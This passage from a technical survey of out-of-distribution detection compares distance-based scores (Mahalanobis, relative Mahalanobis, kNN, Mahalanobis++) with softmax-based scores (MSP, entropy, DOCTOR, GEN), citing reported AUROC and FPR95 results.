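Dropping the nine components that carry nearly all the class information does not hurt detection, and neither does dropping the class labels. Ordinary Euclidean distance, which gives low-variance directions no extra weight, reached only 89.33%. So on this task the detector works mainly because V⁻¹ magnifies small deviations in directions that hardly vary among ID images. The Gaussian model of the classes, which motivated the detector, contributes almost nothing. The result also explains why distance and confidence can make different mistakes, since they rely on largely different parts of the feature vector.

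### Relative Mahalanobis distance

House numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10 photos, but for near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data more closely, the same low-variance directions can hurt detection. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examined a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 photos as OOD data. Along the 120 directions with the most variance, OOD images were farther from the class means than ID images. Along the rest, both were about equally far. Those directions added no signal, but they made up much of the summed distance and obscured the difference along the first 120.

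Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features regardless of class, with mean μ_0 and covariance V_0, and subtracts the distance d_0 to this background:

S(x) = −min_c (d_c(x) − d_0(x))

Apart from a constant, this is twice the log of a likelihood ratio comparing how well the best class fits h with how well the training data as a whole fits it. In a direction where the class means coincide, the spread within a class equals the overall spread, so the class distance and the background distance contribute the same amount and cancel.

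In the two-dimensional example, the background has its mean at (2, 0) and variances of 5 and 0.04. The point (0, 1) has a class distance of 25 and a background distance of 25.8, so its relative distance is −0.8. The class mean (0, 0) also gets −0.8, because the correction removes the second axis entirely, as softmax does. That axis was the reason for flagging (0, 1). Relative distance still differs from softmax along the first axis. It is 4 at both (−3, 0) and (2, 0), although softmax gives one class a probability near 1 at the first point and gives the classes equal probabilities at the second. Relative distance should therefore help when OOD inputs resemble the training images, and hurt when they are unusual in ways unrelated to the classes.

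| Classifier trained on | OOD inputs | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| DNA sequences from known bacteria | DNA sequences from other bacteria | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |

These AUROC figures from Ren and colleagues show large gains over the plain distance on two of the three tasks, but on the photos the gain over MSP is less than one percentage point. On the DNA task, the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.19% to 53.10% between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, while the network's test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%.

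The relative distance mostly loses its advantage over the plain distance in large pretrained networks fine-tuned on the ID classes. For a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.42% on CIFAR-10 photos and the relative distance 93.09%. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions. Changing the covariance matrix is another way to deal with them, and *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that this improved both the plain and the relative distance on near-OOD data.

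### Distance to the nearest training images

The k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) score needs neither class means nor a covariance matrix. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, after a statistical test had rejected the Gaussian assumption for the features of every class. The procedure has three steps:

1. Scale the feature vector of every training image to length 1 and store it.
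2. Scale the feature vector of the new image in the same way, and compute its Euclidean distance to every stored vector.
3. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest, r_k. The score is S(x) = −r_k.

If r_k is small, at least k training images lie near the new image, so it is in a dense region of feature space, whatever that region's shape. Using the k-th neighbor instead of the nearest prevents a single outlying training image from making new images near it seem in-distribution. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. With a random 1% of the ImageNet images stored and k lowered to 10, the detector worked about as well and took no longer per image than MSP.

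Scaling the vectors to length 1 is essential. On an ImageNet network, leaving it out raised FPR95 by about 61 percentage points. ID images tended to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, and two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. Without scaling, ID images therefore often looked more isolated than OOD images.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, average FPR95 over five OOD datasets was 29.15% for kNN and 37.94% for the Mahalanobis detector. The Mahalanobis detector still had the lower FPR95 on three of the five datasets, including house numbers (9.24% against 27.97%), but it did very badly on the other two, with 83.50% on one set of scene photos. kNN did not do that badly on any of the five.

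On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis detector performed very poorly. Its average FPR95 was 87.43%, compared with 58.41% for the energy score and 54.68% for kNN. kNN had a lower average than energy only because of one dataset of textures, where kNN's FPR95 was 10.90%. Energy did better on the three datasets of plants, animals and scenes.

Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding r_k matches the optimal decision rule with an estimated density if OOD inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense ID regions. Near-OOD inputs don't meet this condition because they cluster close to the known classes.

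### Too few samples for the covariance matrix

A covariance matrix V estimated from n feature vectors has rank at most n − 1. If n − 1 is smaller than the number of dimensions D, the sample has no spread in some directions, so V has no inverse. The usual workaround, the pseudoinverse, gives those directions zero weight, so an input can deviate along them by any amount without adding to its distance.

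Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much estimating the covariance matrix from few examples hurts a chatbot's ability to recognize requests that match none of its known intents. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa (D = 768) on five examples per intent. With a covariance matrix estimated from 60 examples, AUROC was 84.98%. Using about 30,000 examples for the matrix raised it to 98.92% without changing the network, so the features were already good enough. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples.

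Someone with only 60 examples can't use that remedy, but can shrink the matrix toward a simpler one:

V_shrunk = (1 − α) V + α (tr V / D) I

Here tr V / D is the average variance per direction and I is the identity matrix. Every direction now has some variance, so the inverse exists. Talur and colleagues fixed α at 0.1. The Ledoit–Wolf method instead computes the α that minimizes the expected squared error of the matrix, and it gave nearly identical results.

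| Dataset, 5 examples per intent | Plain covariance | Shrunk covariance | MSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROSTD | 85.13% | 94.39% | 92.13% |
| ROSTD with 3 broad intents | 71.39% | 94.94% | 92.96% |
| SNIPS | 76.63% | 90.23% | 89.27% |
| CLINC150 | 94.34% | 94.84% | 94.08% |

Without shrinkage, the distance score is clearly worse than maximum softmax probability (MSP) on the first three datasets. With shrinkage, it is slightly better. Shrinkage helps little on CLINC150 because five examples for each of its 150 intents already give 750 examples, and with ten per intent it no longer helps there.

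Shrinkage is still used on larger problems. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) scores each object in an image by its distance to the nearest class mean, using one shared covariance matrix estimated with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The drawback of shrinkage is that it raises the smallest variances, which reduces the weight of the low-variance directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found useful.

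### Unequal feature lengths and Mahalanobis++

The Mahalanobis detector can also fail with more than a million training images. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two ImageNet networks on NINCO, an OOD dataset cleaned of images that show ImageNet classes. A SwinV2 network classified ImageNet photos more accurately than a vision transformer (87.1% against 84.5%), but its FPR95 with the Mahalanobis detector was higher (58.2% against 31.3%).

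They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. In a high-dimensional Gaussian class, nearly all vectors have about the same length, close to the square root of tr V + |μ_c|². The transformer's features roughly followed this pattern. In the SwinV2 network, lengths varied widely both within and between classes. A class with short vectors also tends to have a small spread, so a covariance matrix averaged over all classes is too wide for it. An OOD image with a short feature vector therefore gets a small distance and is mistaken for ID.

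This explains why the detector sometimes accepts plain black or single-color images, which any usable detector should flag. Such images activate the network only weakly and produce short feature vectors.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances. On NINCO, this cut the SwinV2 network's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. The plain detector had an FPR95 of at least 10% on ten of 17 types of synthetic image, while Mahalanobis++ stayed below 10% on all 17.

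Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD datasets. The table shows the average FPR95.

| Score | Original features | Features scaled to length 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| kNN | – | 48.9% |

Scaling improved the plain distance on all but three networks. Two of these are vision transformers whose features already had regular lengths, and the third is a ResNet-50. With scaling, the relative distance loses its small advantage over the plain one. The kNN score beat the Mahalanobis detector in the tests by Sun and colleagues, but here it does worse on average than even the unscaled Mahalanobis distance. Avoiding the Gaussian assumption seems to matter less once the features fit it reasonably well.

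Scaling discards the length of the feature vector. Where OOD images have shorter feature vectors, as Sun and colleagues observed, length alone would help identify them. Müller and Hein show that this pattern doesn't always hold, and their averages suggest that including length in a Mahalanobis distance hurts detection more than it helps.

### Training data from one narrow domain

None of these corrections helps if the features don't encode what is unusual about an input. This is a particular risk when all the training images are of one kind, such as microscope images of tissue. A network can learn to tell tissue types apart without encoding that the images came from a microscope, because they all did.

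Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) formalize this as a theorem in *Domain Feature Collapse*. They split the input into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which are independent of the class features and indicate what kind of image it is. They assume that training finds a representation that keeps everything needed to predict the label and is otherwise as compressed as possible. Under these assumptions, the representation contains no information about the domain. They acknowledge that real training doesn't compress this thoroughly, so the theorem describes a limiting case.

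They tested it by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on each of several narrow datasets, including tissue, satellite images and food. Each time, they left out a third of the classes to serve as in-domain OOD data. The out-of-domain data came from unrelated sources such as digits, house numbers and scenes. The table shows average FPR95. (They used the OpenOOD software, so their FPR95 probably treats OOD inputs as positive.)

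| Score | Unknown classes, same domain | Other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| kNN | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| kNN on pretrained features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Domain filter, then kNN | 64.3% | 2.5% |

An average FPR95 of 16.2% is poor for telling tissue from handwritten digits, but it would be 95% if the features had collapsed completely. The features must therefore still hold much information about the domain, and the Mahalanobis distance recovers more of it than MSP does. Some cases are much worse than the average, such as the food classifier, for which the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 52.1% on other domains.

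The pretrained features in the fourth row come from DINOv2, a vision model trained on a wide variety of unlabeled images. They are nearly perfect for detecting images from a foreign domain but bad at detecting a new class within the same domain. The domain filter therefore first flags any image whose kNN distance in DINOv2's feature space exceeds that of 99% of the training images, then passes the rest to an ordinary detector that uses the classifier's own features. This requires running a second network on every image, and the first step flags about 1% of ID images. The filter also depends on clean training data. In a dataset of rock photos, outliers such as a picture of a marble countertop raised the filter's threshold so much that FPR95 on other domains stayed at 52.5%. Setting the threshold at the 98th percentile instead of the 99th lowered FPR95 to 27.9%.

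Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) examined the geometry behind the failure in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. In six of eight narrow datasets, the variance of a ResNet-50's features was spread over roughly as many directions, out of 2,048, as there were classes. In nearly all of their runs, OOD images deviated more than ID images outside those directions, but the deviations were small. Dividing by the tiny variance there compensates for their size only if the covariance matrix is left unshrunk, because the shrinkage that makes its inverse stable also limits how much the distance can magnify them.

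Their remedy is to change how the classifier is trained. They take features from a frozen DINOv2 teacher, remove the directions that separate the class means, and train the classifier to predict the remaining features as well as the labels. They discard the teacher after training, so the deployed classifier is no slower than before. With the Mahalanobis detector, average FPR95 (treating OOD inputs as positive) fell from 25.55% to 13.94% on other domains and from 70.12% to 59.07% on unknown classes from the same domain. The gain was much smaller when the classifier was itself a fine-tuned DINOv2, and they consider the detection of new classes within a narrow domain "largely unsolved".

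## What is lost when the outputs are reduced to one number

Suppose a classifier with the classes dog, wolf, cat and truck produces these softmax vectors for two images:

| Vector | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Both images get the label "dog" with an MSP of 0.60. Many real dog photos would produce a vector like A because dogs look like wolves, but vector B is strange because dogs don't look like trucks. The two vectors contain the same four numbers, so any score that ignores which class each number belongs to is the same for both. The entropy is 0.85, the gap between the top two probabilities is 0.25, and the squared probabilities add up to 0.48.

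Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, define this property for a list of distances to the classes, and the definition carries over to softmax vectors. A score f is order-blind (their term is "permutation invariant") if

f(p_1, …, p_C) = f(p_π(1), …, p_π(C))

for every reordering π of the classes. Such a score depends only on the sorted vector, which is (0.60, 0.35, 0.04, 0.01) for both images. Combining several order-blind scores doesn't help, because the result is order-blind too. In a ten-class classifier, there are 9! = 362,880 ways to assign nine different probabilities to the classes below the top one, and an order-blind score gives all of them the same value.

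### The best detector also thresholds one number

It would be wrong to conclude that a detector needs more than one number to decide between "accept" and "flag". Suppose someone knew the density of ID inputs, p_id(x), and the density of OOD inputs, p_ood(x). The best detector would compute the likelihood ratio

r(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

and flag every input whose ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics that Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) apply to OOD detection in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, no other rule catches more OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

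The lemma holds because flagging a small group of similar inputs catches OOD inputs in proportion to p_ood and causes false alarms in proportion to p_id. To catch the most OOD inputs within a limit on false alarms, a detector should start with the groups that have the highest ratio of p_ood to p_id, since they yield the most OOD inputs per false alarm. Since this holds for every limit, the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC, as *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out.

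The same argument applies to a detector that sees only the softmax vector. It should compare how often ID and OOD inputs produce that vector, and this ratio can be different for A and B. Here are some invented frequencies, per 100,000 images:

| Source of images | Vectors close to A | Vectors close to B | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID images | 1,000 | 20 | – | – |
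| OOD: coyotes | 15,000 | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| OOD: assorted objects | 500 | 500 | 0.5 | 25 |

B is the suspicious vector if the OOD images are assorted objects, but if they are coyotes it is A, the "ordinary" confusion, because a coyote looks like something between a dog and a wolf. MSP is therefore a badly chosen number, and the right number depends on OOD data that nobody has when building the detector.

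### Guessing the OOD distribution

Most detectors make an assumption, usually implicit, about the missing p_ood. According to *FLatS* (2023), most distance-based detectors estimate only the ID density and treat OOD inputs as uniformly distributed. p_ood is then constant, so ranking inputs by ID density is the same as ranking them by the likelihood ratio. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this to defend density estimation, showing that it gives the best possible AUROC in any representation where OOD data are uniform.

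That defense is correct, but its condition is hard to meet. Stretching or bending the feature space changes both densities but not their ratio, and data that are uniform in one representation generally aren't in another. Li and colleagues give an example where even perfect knowledge of the ID density isn't enough. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. Scoring by the true ID density flags inputs far from 0 on either side and gives an AUROC of 85.5%. The likelihood ratio rises with x, so the best rule is to flag large values of x, which gives 92.1%. The density score does worse because it also flags large negative values, which adds false alarms and catches almost no OOD inputs.

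Another option is to train a detector to separate ID data from a sample of OOD data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that an ideal detector of this kind is optimal for the OOD data it was trained on. How well it handles other OOD data depends on the training data.

Lee and Kang measured how much of the benefit remains on OOD datasets not used for fitting. They first fitted a linear detector to the feature vectors of ID and OOD images and tested it on new images from the same OOD dataset. They then repeated the test with the detector fitted to the other OOD datasets instead of the target one. The table shows average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

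| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance-based score, nothing fitted to OOD data | 89.13% | 80.84% |
| Fitted, tested on the same OOD dataset | 98.91% | 94.51% |
| Fitted, tested on a left-out OOD dataset | 91.65% | 74.70% |

The fitted detector mostly learned to recognize particular datasets. When the OOD dataset is new, it loses about three quarters of its gain on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 it is worse than the score that used no OOD data.

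Lee and Kang also found a risk in using class identities. They fitted detectors to the distances from an image to every class, either in class order or sorted by size. When the detectors were moved to a left-out dataset, AUROC fell by 3.11 points on ImageNet and 6.83 on CIFAR-100 with sorted distances, and by 8.33 and 16.83 with distances in class order. A plausible reason is that each OOD dataset lies near particular classes, which a detector can memorize only if its inputs identify the classes. The risk is greater for detectors trained on OOD examples than for a class template, which averages only ID images. Such a template would separate A from B because real dogs rarely get a high truck probability.

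### Where the information goes

A typical CIFAR-10 network, such as a ResNet-18, turns an image into 512 features, then ten logits, then ten probabilities. MSP uses only the largest probability.

| Step | Independent numbers | What disappears | Can a full-softmax score use it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features to logits | 512 → 10 | Differences between images that don't affect any logit | No |
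| Logits to softmax | 10 → 9 | The common offset of the logits | No |
| Softmax to MSP | 9 → 1 | How the remaining probability is spread, and over which classes | Yes |

The ten probabilities add up to 1, so only nine are independent. Each step is a fixed function of the one before, so later steps cannot recover information that an earlier step removed. The best possible detector at any step is therefore no better than the best one at the step before.

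The last layer multiplies the feature vector by a 10 × 512 matrix to produce the logits, so the features can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. In the experiment by Kamoi and Kobayashi, the Mahalanobis distance detected house numbers almost entirely through directions that the classifier hardly used, and most of that signal never reaches the softmax vector. Detectors such as CORE avoid this loss by combining confidence with information from the features.

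**Logits to softmax.** The offset that softmax cancels may still say something about how typical the input is. Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate this with two equally common classes in one dimension, which have means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 1. A linear last layer can classify them perfectly well with the logits 2x − 2 and −2x − 2. Using −½(x − 2)² and −½(x + 2)² instead gives the same softmax vector for every x, because both logits have simply dropped by x²/2. The energy score is very different, though:

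| x | MSP | Energy score, linear logits | Energy score, squared-distance logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | above 0.9999 | 10.00 | −8.00 |

The last column is the log of the ID density, up to a constant. It correctly ranks x = 6, which is four standard deviations from the nearest class mean, as by far the least typical input. MSP and the energy of the linear logits both rank it as the most typical. Access to the logits therefore isn't enough if they don't include the useful offset.

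Morteza and Li's score, GEM, computes the squared-distance version from the feature vector. On a CIFAR-100 network, its average FPR95 was 57.03%, compared with 73.60% for the energy score. On CIFAR-10, GEM did worse, at 37.21% compared with 33.01% for the energy score. Its results were nearly identical to the Mahalanobis detector's in both cases, as expected, because the log-sum-exp is close to its largest term.

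**Softmax to MSP.** This is the only loss that a full-softmax score can repair, and order-blind scores repair only part of it.

Some information never reaches the features, as in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks that gave dogs the same features as cats. No score can recover that information, but a network can be trained to keep more of it. When Yang and colleagues used a teacher network to do this for a ResNet-50 trained on a narrow domain, all eight scores they tested improved on average. Even for the energy score, which uses only the logits, FPR95 fell from 52.69% to 41.73% on images from other domains.

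### When the full softmax vector adds nothing

With two classes, the two softmax probabilities are m and 1 − m, where m is the MSP. As m rises from 0.5 to 1, the entropy steadily falls, while the gap between the probabilities and the sum of their squares rise. All of these scores therefore rank inputs in the same order from most to least confident, and have the same AUROC and FPR95. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order either. There is therefore no point in comparing these scores for a yes-or-no classifier, such as one that looks for a single disease in scans. MaxLogit and energy can still differ from MSP because they depend on the logits' shared offset, which softmax removes. A detector can also set a separate threshold for each predicted class.

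MSP and entropy can disagree even with only three classes. The softmax output (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is more ID-like than (0.5, 0.5, 0) by MSP but less ID-like by entropy.

The second case is a classifier so confident that nearly every softmax vector is close to one-hot, with one entry near 1 and the rest near 0. In the usual 32-bit format, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads by about 17, and in 16-bit format a lead of about 8 is enough. Inputs with larger leads all get the same score. Jaeger and colleagues found that, for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding in 32-bit format lowered the AUROC for telling correct labels from wrong ones by 9%. They recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before the softmax, or applying temperature scaling first.

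A score computed from the whole softmax vector can also fail to separate inputs when the network is very confident. If the other probabilities are around one in a billion, they barely affect the entropy or the distance to a template, and rounding errors can decide the order. Floating-point numbers are much finer near 0 than near 1, so they can still represent differences between the tiny probabilities, and a score based on the logarithms of these probabilities can tell inputs apart. It is unclear whether differences that small carry information about the image, since they have almost no effect on the training loss.

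### Telling kinds of OOD input apart

One number can be enough to decide whether to accept or flag an input, but the user may have more than two options. A corrupted photo might need cleaning, while photos of an unknown class might be worth labeling and adding to the training data. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a single score can't support such choices.

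Different distributions can produce exactly the same scores. Suppose that 90% of the ID images with an MSP of 0.60 have softmax vector A and 10% have softmax vector B. Halving the weight of the A images, then rescaling both groups so that their total weight stays the same, gives a new distribution with shares of 82% and 18%. Halving the weight of the B images instead gives 95% and 5%. Neither change affects how many images have an MSP of 0.60, so any detector based only on MSP would flag the same share of inputs from all three distributions.

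The proof covers any score that gives the same value to different inputs, apart from trivial exceptions. It also works for the full softmax vector, or for a list of a hundred measurements, as long as different inputs can share the same values. The result therefore shows that every lossy summary misses some possible OOD data, but it doesn't show that one number is too few or that realistic OOD data would be missed.

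Jaziri and colleagues used five kinds of OOD input for CIFAR-10: photos with adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier, mirrored photos, photos with 20% of the pixels blacked out, images of butterflies, and images of handwritten digits. They trained a small network to identify the kind of input from a detector's output.

| Detector | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy in naming the kind, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet | Accuracy in naming the kind, ImageNet |
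| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 82.6% | 37.6% | 50.2% | 20.2% |
| Energy | 81.9% | 43.1% | 50.6% | 23.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 49.6% | 64.0% | 19.0% |
| All single-number detectors together | – | 70.8% | – | 33.7% |
| DISC | 82.6% | 71.3% | 74.0% | 62.0% |

DISC, the paper's own method, adds noise to an image at several strengths, removes it with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to undo noise), and compares the images before and after in several ways, including pixel error, texture and perceived similarity. This produces a long list of numbers but takes much more computation than a single pass through a classifier.

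On CIFAR-10, the scores that separate ID from OOD inputs about as well as DISC are much worse at telling the kinds of OOD input apart. But combining the ordinary detectors does almost as well as DISC at this, so most of the information was already spread over their scores. The ImageNet results are weaker evidence about the limits of a single number, because MSP and energy barely beat chance at detecting these OOD inputs and could hardly be expected to sort them by kind.

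DISC also needs labeled examples of each kind of OOD input to reach these accuracies. When the task is only to detect whether an input is OOD, DISC turns its list of numbers into a single anomaly score.

### Do these detectors ask the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think a classifier trained only on ID classes is unsuited to OOD detection, whichever score is used, because its training doesn't require it to learn the features that separate those classes from everything else. Neither its confidence nor its feature distances measure the likelihood ratio.

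To find out how much information is missing, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", to separate the features of ID and OOD images in four ImageNet networks. Although it was trained on OOD images, it couldn't fully separate the harder OOD datasets. They also used OOD data to pick the best number of principal components for the Mahalanobis detector. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, so irrelevant directions in feature space had been making detection much worse. But in one vision transformer, the 32 components that helped most with one OOD dataset made detection worse on two others.

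They go on to reject most of the popular remedies:

- Adding a "none of these" class works only if the training examples resemble the OOD inputs that turn up later. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognized bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice.
- Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on a set of OOD images, improved detection on most datasets of unknown classes but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy on altered photos of the known classes by more than 10%.
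- Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how much plausible models disagree. With more ID data the models agree more, even on OOD inputs, so detection can get worse.
- Adding MSP to the Mahalanobis score helped some networks with textures, but had no clear advantage on other datasets.
- Larger networks help slowly. Even a very large DINOv2 model left an error of over 5% on a hard near-OOD dataset that the oracle couldn't remove.

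Strong evidence shows that current scores fall well short of the oracle, but the oracle trains on the same OOD dataset it is tested on. Lee and Kang's results suggest that much of its advantage comes from recognizing that dataset, which a detector for unknown inputs could not do. These results support Li and colleagues' claim that the useful features differ between OOD datasets, but they also mean that the gap to the oracle overstates how much better a general detector could be.

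Some apparent failures occur simply because the training data included the OOD class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examines a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing, with memos as the OOD class. Both the classifier's training data and the data that defined "normal" for the detector included memos. Retraining without memos raised the detector's AUROC to 91.1% and that of the Mahalanobis distance from 55.5% to 93.7%. The broader problem remained across 19 settings without this error, where a classifier trained with OOD labels reached between 87% and 100% and no detector fitted only to ID data matched it.

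Paplhám and colleagues show that the best score depends on the user's goal. The likelihood ratio is best for detecting inputs from a different distribution, but it does not account for whether the classifier's label is right. Someone who wants to avoid acting on wrong labels should reject the inputs with the highest expected error, including ambiguous ID images. For that purpose, the score should measure doubt about the label, and MSP is a reasonable place to start.

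## Scoring the shape of the whole softmax vector

When MSP is low, the remaining probability may be concentrated on one other class or spread over many. Scores that use the whole softmax vector, or all its larger entries, can distinguish these two cases. Like MSP, the scores in this section ignore which class each probability belongs to, so they can't distinguish an input that might be a dog or a wolf from one that might be a dog or a truck.

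### Shannon entropy and collision entropy

The standard score of this kind is Shannon entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c

It is 0 if one class has all the probability and log C if all C classes have equal shares. Collision entropy uses squares instead:

H₂(p) = −log Σ p_c²

The sum of squares is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the softmax vector match. Both entropies are high for uncertain outputs, so a detector uses −H or −H₂ as its score.

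Here are two vectors over ten classes with the same MSP. The last column is GEN, a generalized entropy described below.

| Softmax vector | MSP | Shannon | Collision | GEN (γ = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55, 0.45, then eight 0s | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1.74 |
| 0.55, then nine 0.05s | 0.55 | 1.68 | 1.12 | 7.51 |

All three entropies rate the second vector as less ID-like, but collision entropy changes the least because squaring shrinks small probabilities almost to zero. For confident outputs, collision entropy hardly differs from MSP. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes has an MSP of 0.95. Moving the other 5% from an even spread onto a single class raises the sum of squares from 0.9025 to 0.905, about as much as raising MSP by 0.0013 would. The same move lowers Shannon entropy from 0.54 to 0.20.

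Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, use the sum of squares to catch wrong labels, whether the input is ID or OOD. With g = Σ p_c², their detector rejects a label if (1 − g)/g exceeds a threshold. That ratio falls as g rises, so DOCTOR ranks inputs exactly as collision entropy does. (A second version puts MSP in place of g and ranks inputs as MSP does.)

The ideal detector of wrong labels would use the true probability of error, which nobody knows. Granese and colleagues prove that this probability lies between 1 − √g and 1 − g, plus or minus a term that grows with the distance between the softmax vector and the true class probabilities. For the second vector above, the range without that term is 0.43 to 0.675. If the softmax vector matched the true class probabilities, the probability of error would be exactly 1 − MSP, or 0.45, so the bound is no reason to prefer the sum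 of squares to MSP. However, they report that DOCTOR caught wrong labels better than MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance.

For OOD detection with few classes, switching from MSP to entropy gains very little. In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with six loss functions and tested both scores on CIFAR-100 photos and house numbers. Entropy had the higher average AUROC in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.15 to 0.54 percentage points. The loss function mattered far more, with entropy's AUROC on house numbers ranging from 87.57% to 94.87% depending on the loss.

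### GEN and the small probabilities

Where squaring suppresses small probabilities, GEN magnifies them. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, sort the softmax vector from largest to smallest and compute

GEN(p) = Σ p_m^γ (1 − p_m)^γ

over the top M classes, with γ between 0 and 1. The detector's score is −GEN. Their reasoning is that training pushes the outputs for ID images toward a one-hot vector, for which GEN is 0, so even a slight deviation from one-hot may be a warning.

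The table shows how much a single class adds to each sum.

| Probability of the class | Sum of squares | Shannon entropy | GEN, γ = 0.5 | GEN, γ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0069 | 0.032 | 0.50 |
| 0.000001 | 10⁻¹² | 0.000014 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

With γ = 0.1, dividing a small probability by 1,000 only halves its contribution.

This sensitivity is a problem when there are many classes. Suppose the 900 least likely of 1,000 classes have a probability of one in a million each. Together they hold only 0.09% of the probability, but they add 226 to GEN, while no single class can add more than 0.87. If their probabilities all doubled, GEN would rise by another 16. Random variation in classes unrelated to the image could then outweigh everything the top classes contribute, so GEN includes only the M most likely classes. Liu and colleagues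 set M to 100 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

A small γ has much the same effect as a high temperature, because raising a softmax probability to the power γ is equivalent to dividing the logits by 1/γ, apart from the normalization. With γ = 0.1 and a confident output, each class below the top one adds about exp((z_j − z_max)/10), and the same terms determine MSP at temperature 10. GEN differs from that score mainly in leaving out the least probable classes and in how it treats the top class.

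### How well GEN works

Liu and colleagues tested GEN on six ImageNet classifiers with γ = 0.1 and M = 100. The values are averages over four OOD datasets, and all rows except the last show AUROC.

| Network | MSP | Energy | Shannon entropy | GEN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT | 76.97% | 77.44% | 78.61% | 80.00% |
| Swin | 87.58% | 87.81% | 89.60% | 91.46% |
| RepVGG | 78.02% | 76.29% | 79.01% | 81.33% |
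| ResNet-50-D | 77.99% | 71.25% | 78.82% | 82.75% |
| ViT | 89.33% | 94.89% | 91.91% | 94.31% |
| DeiT | 79.44% | 72.81% | 80.61% | 84.61% |
| Average AUROC | 81.56% | 80.08% | 83.09% | 85.74% |
| Average FPR95 | 61.52% | 61.05% | 57.63% | 54.53% |

Shannon entropy has a higher AUROC than MSP on every network, and GEN has a higher one than Shannon entropy. The paper's advertised average improvement of at least 3.5% excludes the comparison with Shannon entropy, where the gain is 2.65 percentage points. However, the energy score does slightly better than GEN on the ViT, and on BiT, GEN has a worse FPR95 than MSP (81.00% against 78.69%).

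The settings γ = 0.1 and M = 100 also came from experiments on these OOD datasets. On two scene datasets not used to choose them, GEN still beat the other scores that need no training data, but by only about 1%.

In Liu and colleagues' own results, the Mahalanobis distance, which is computed from features, averaged an AUROC of 88.95% on the same six networks. This suggests that the features hold more extra information than Liu and colleagues expect on the basis of neural collapse. GEN's practical advantage is that it needs neither features nor training data, so it works with a classifier that outputs only probabilities.

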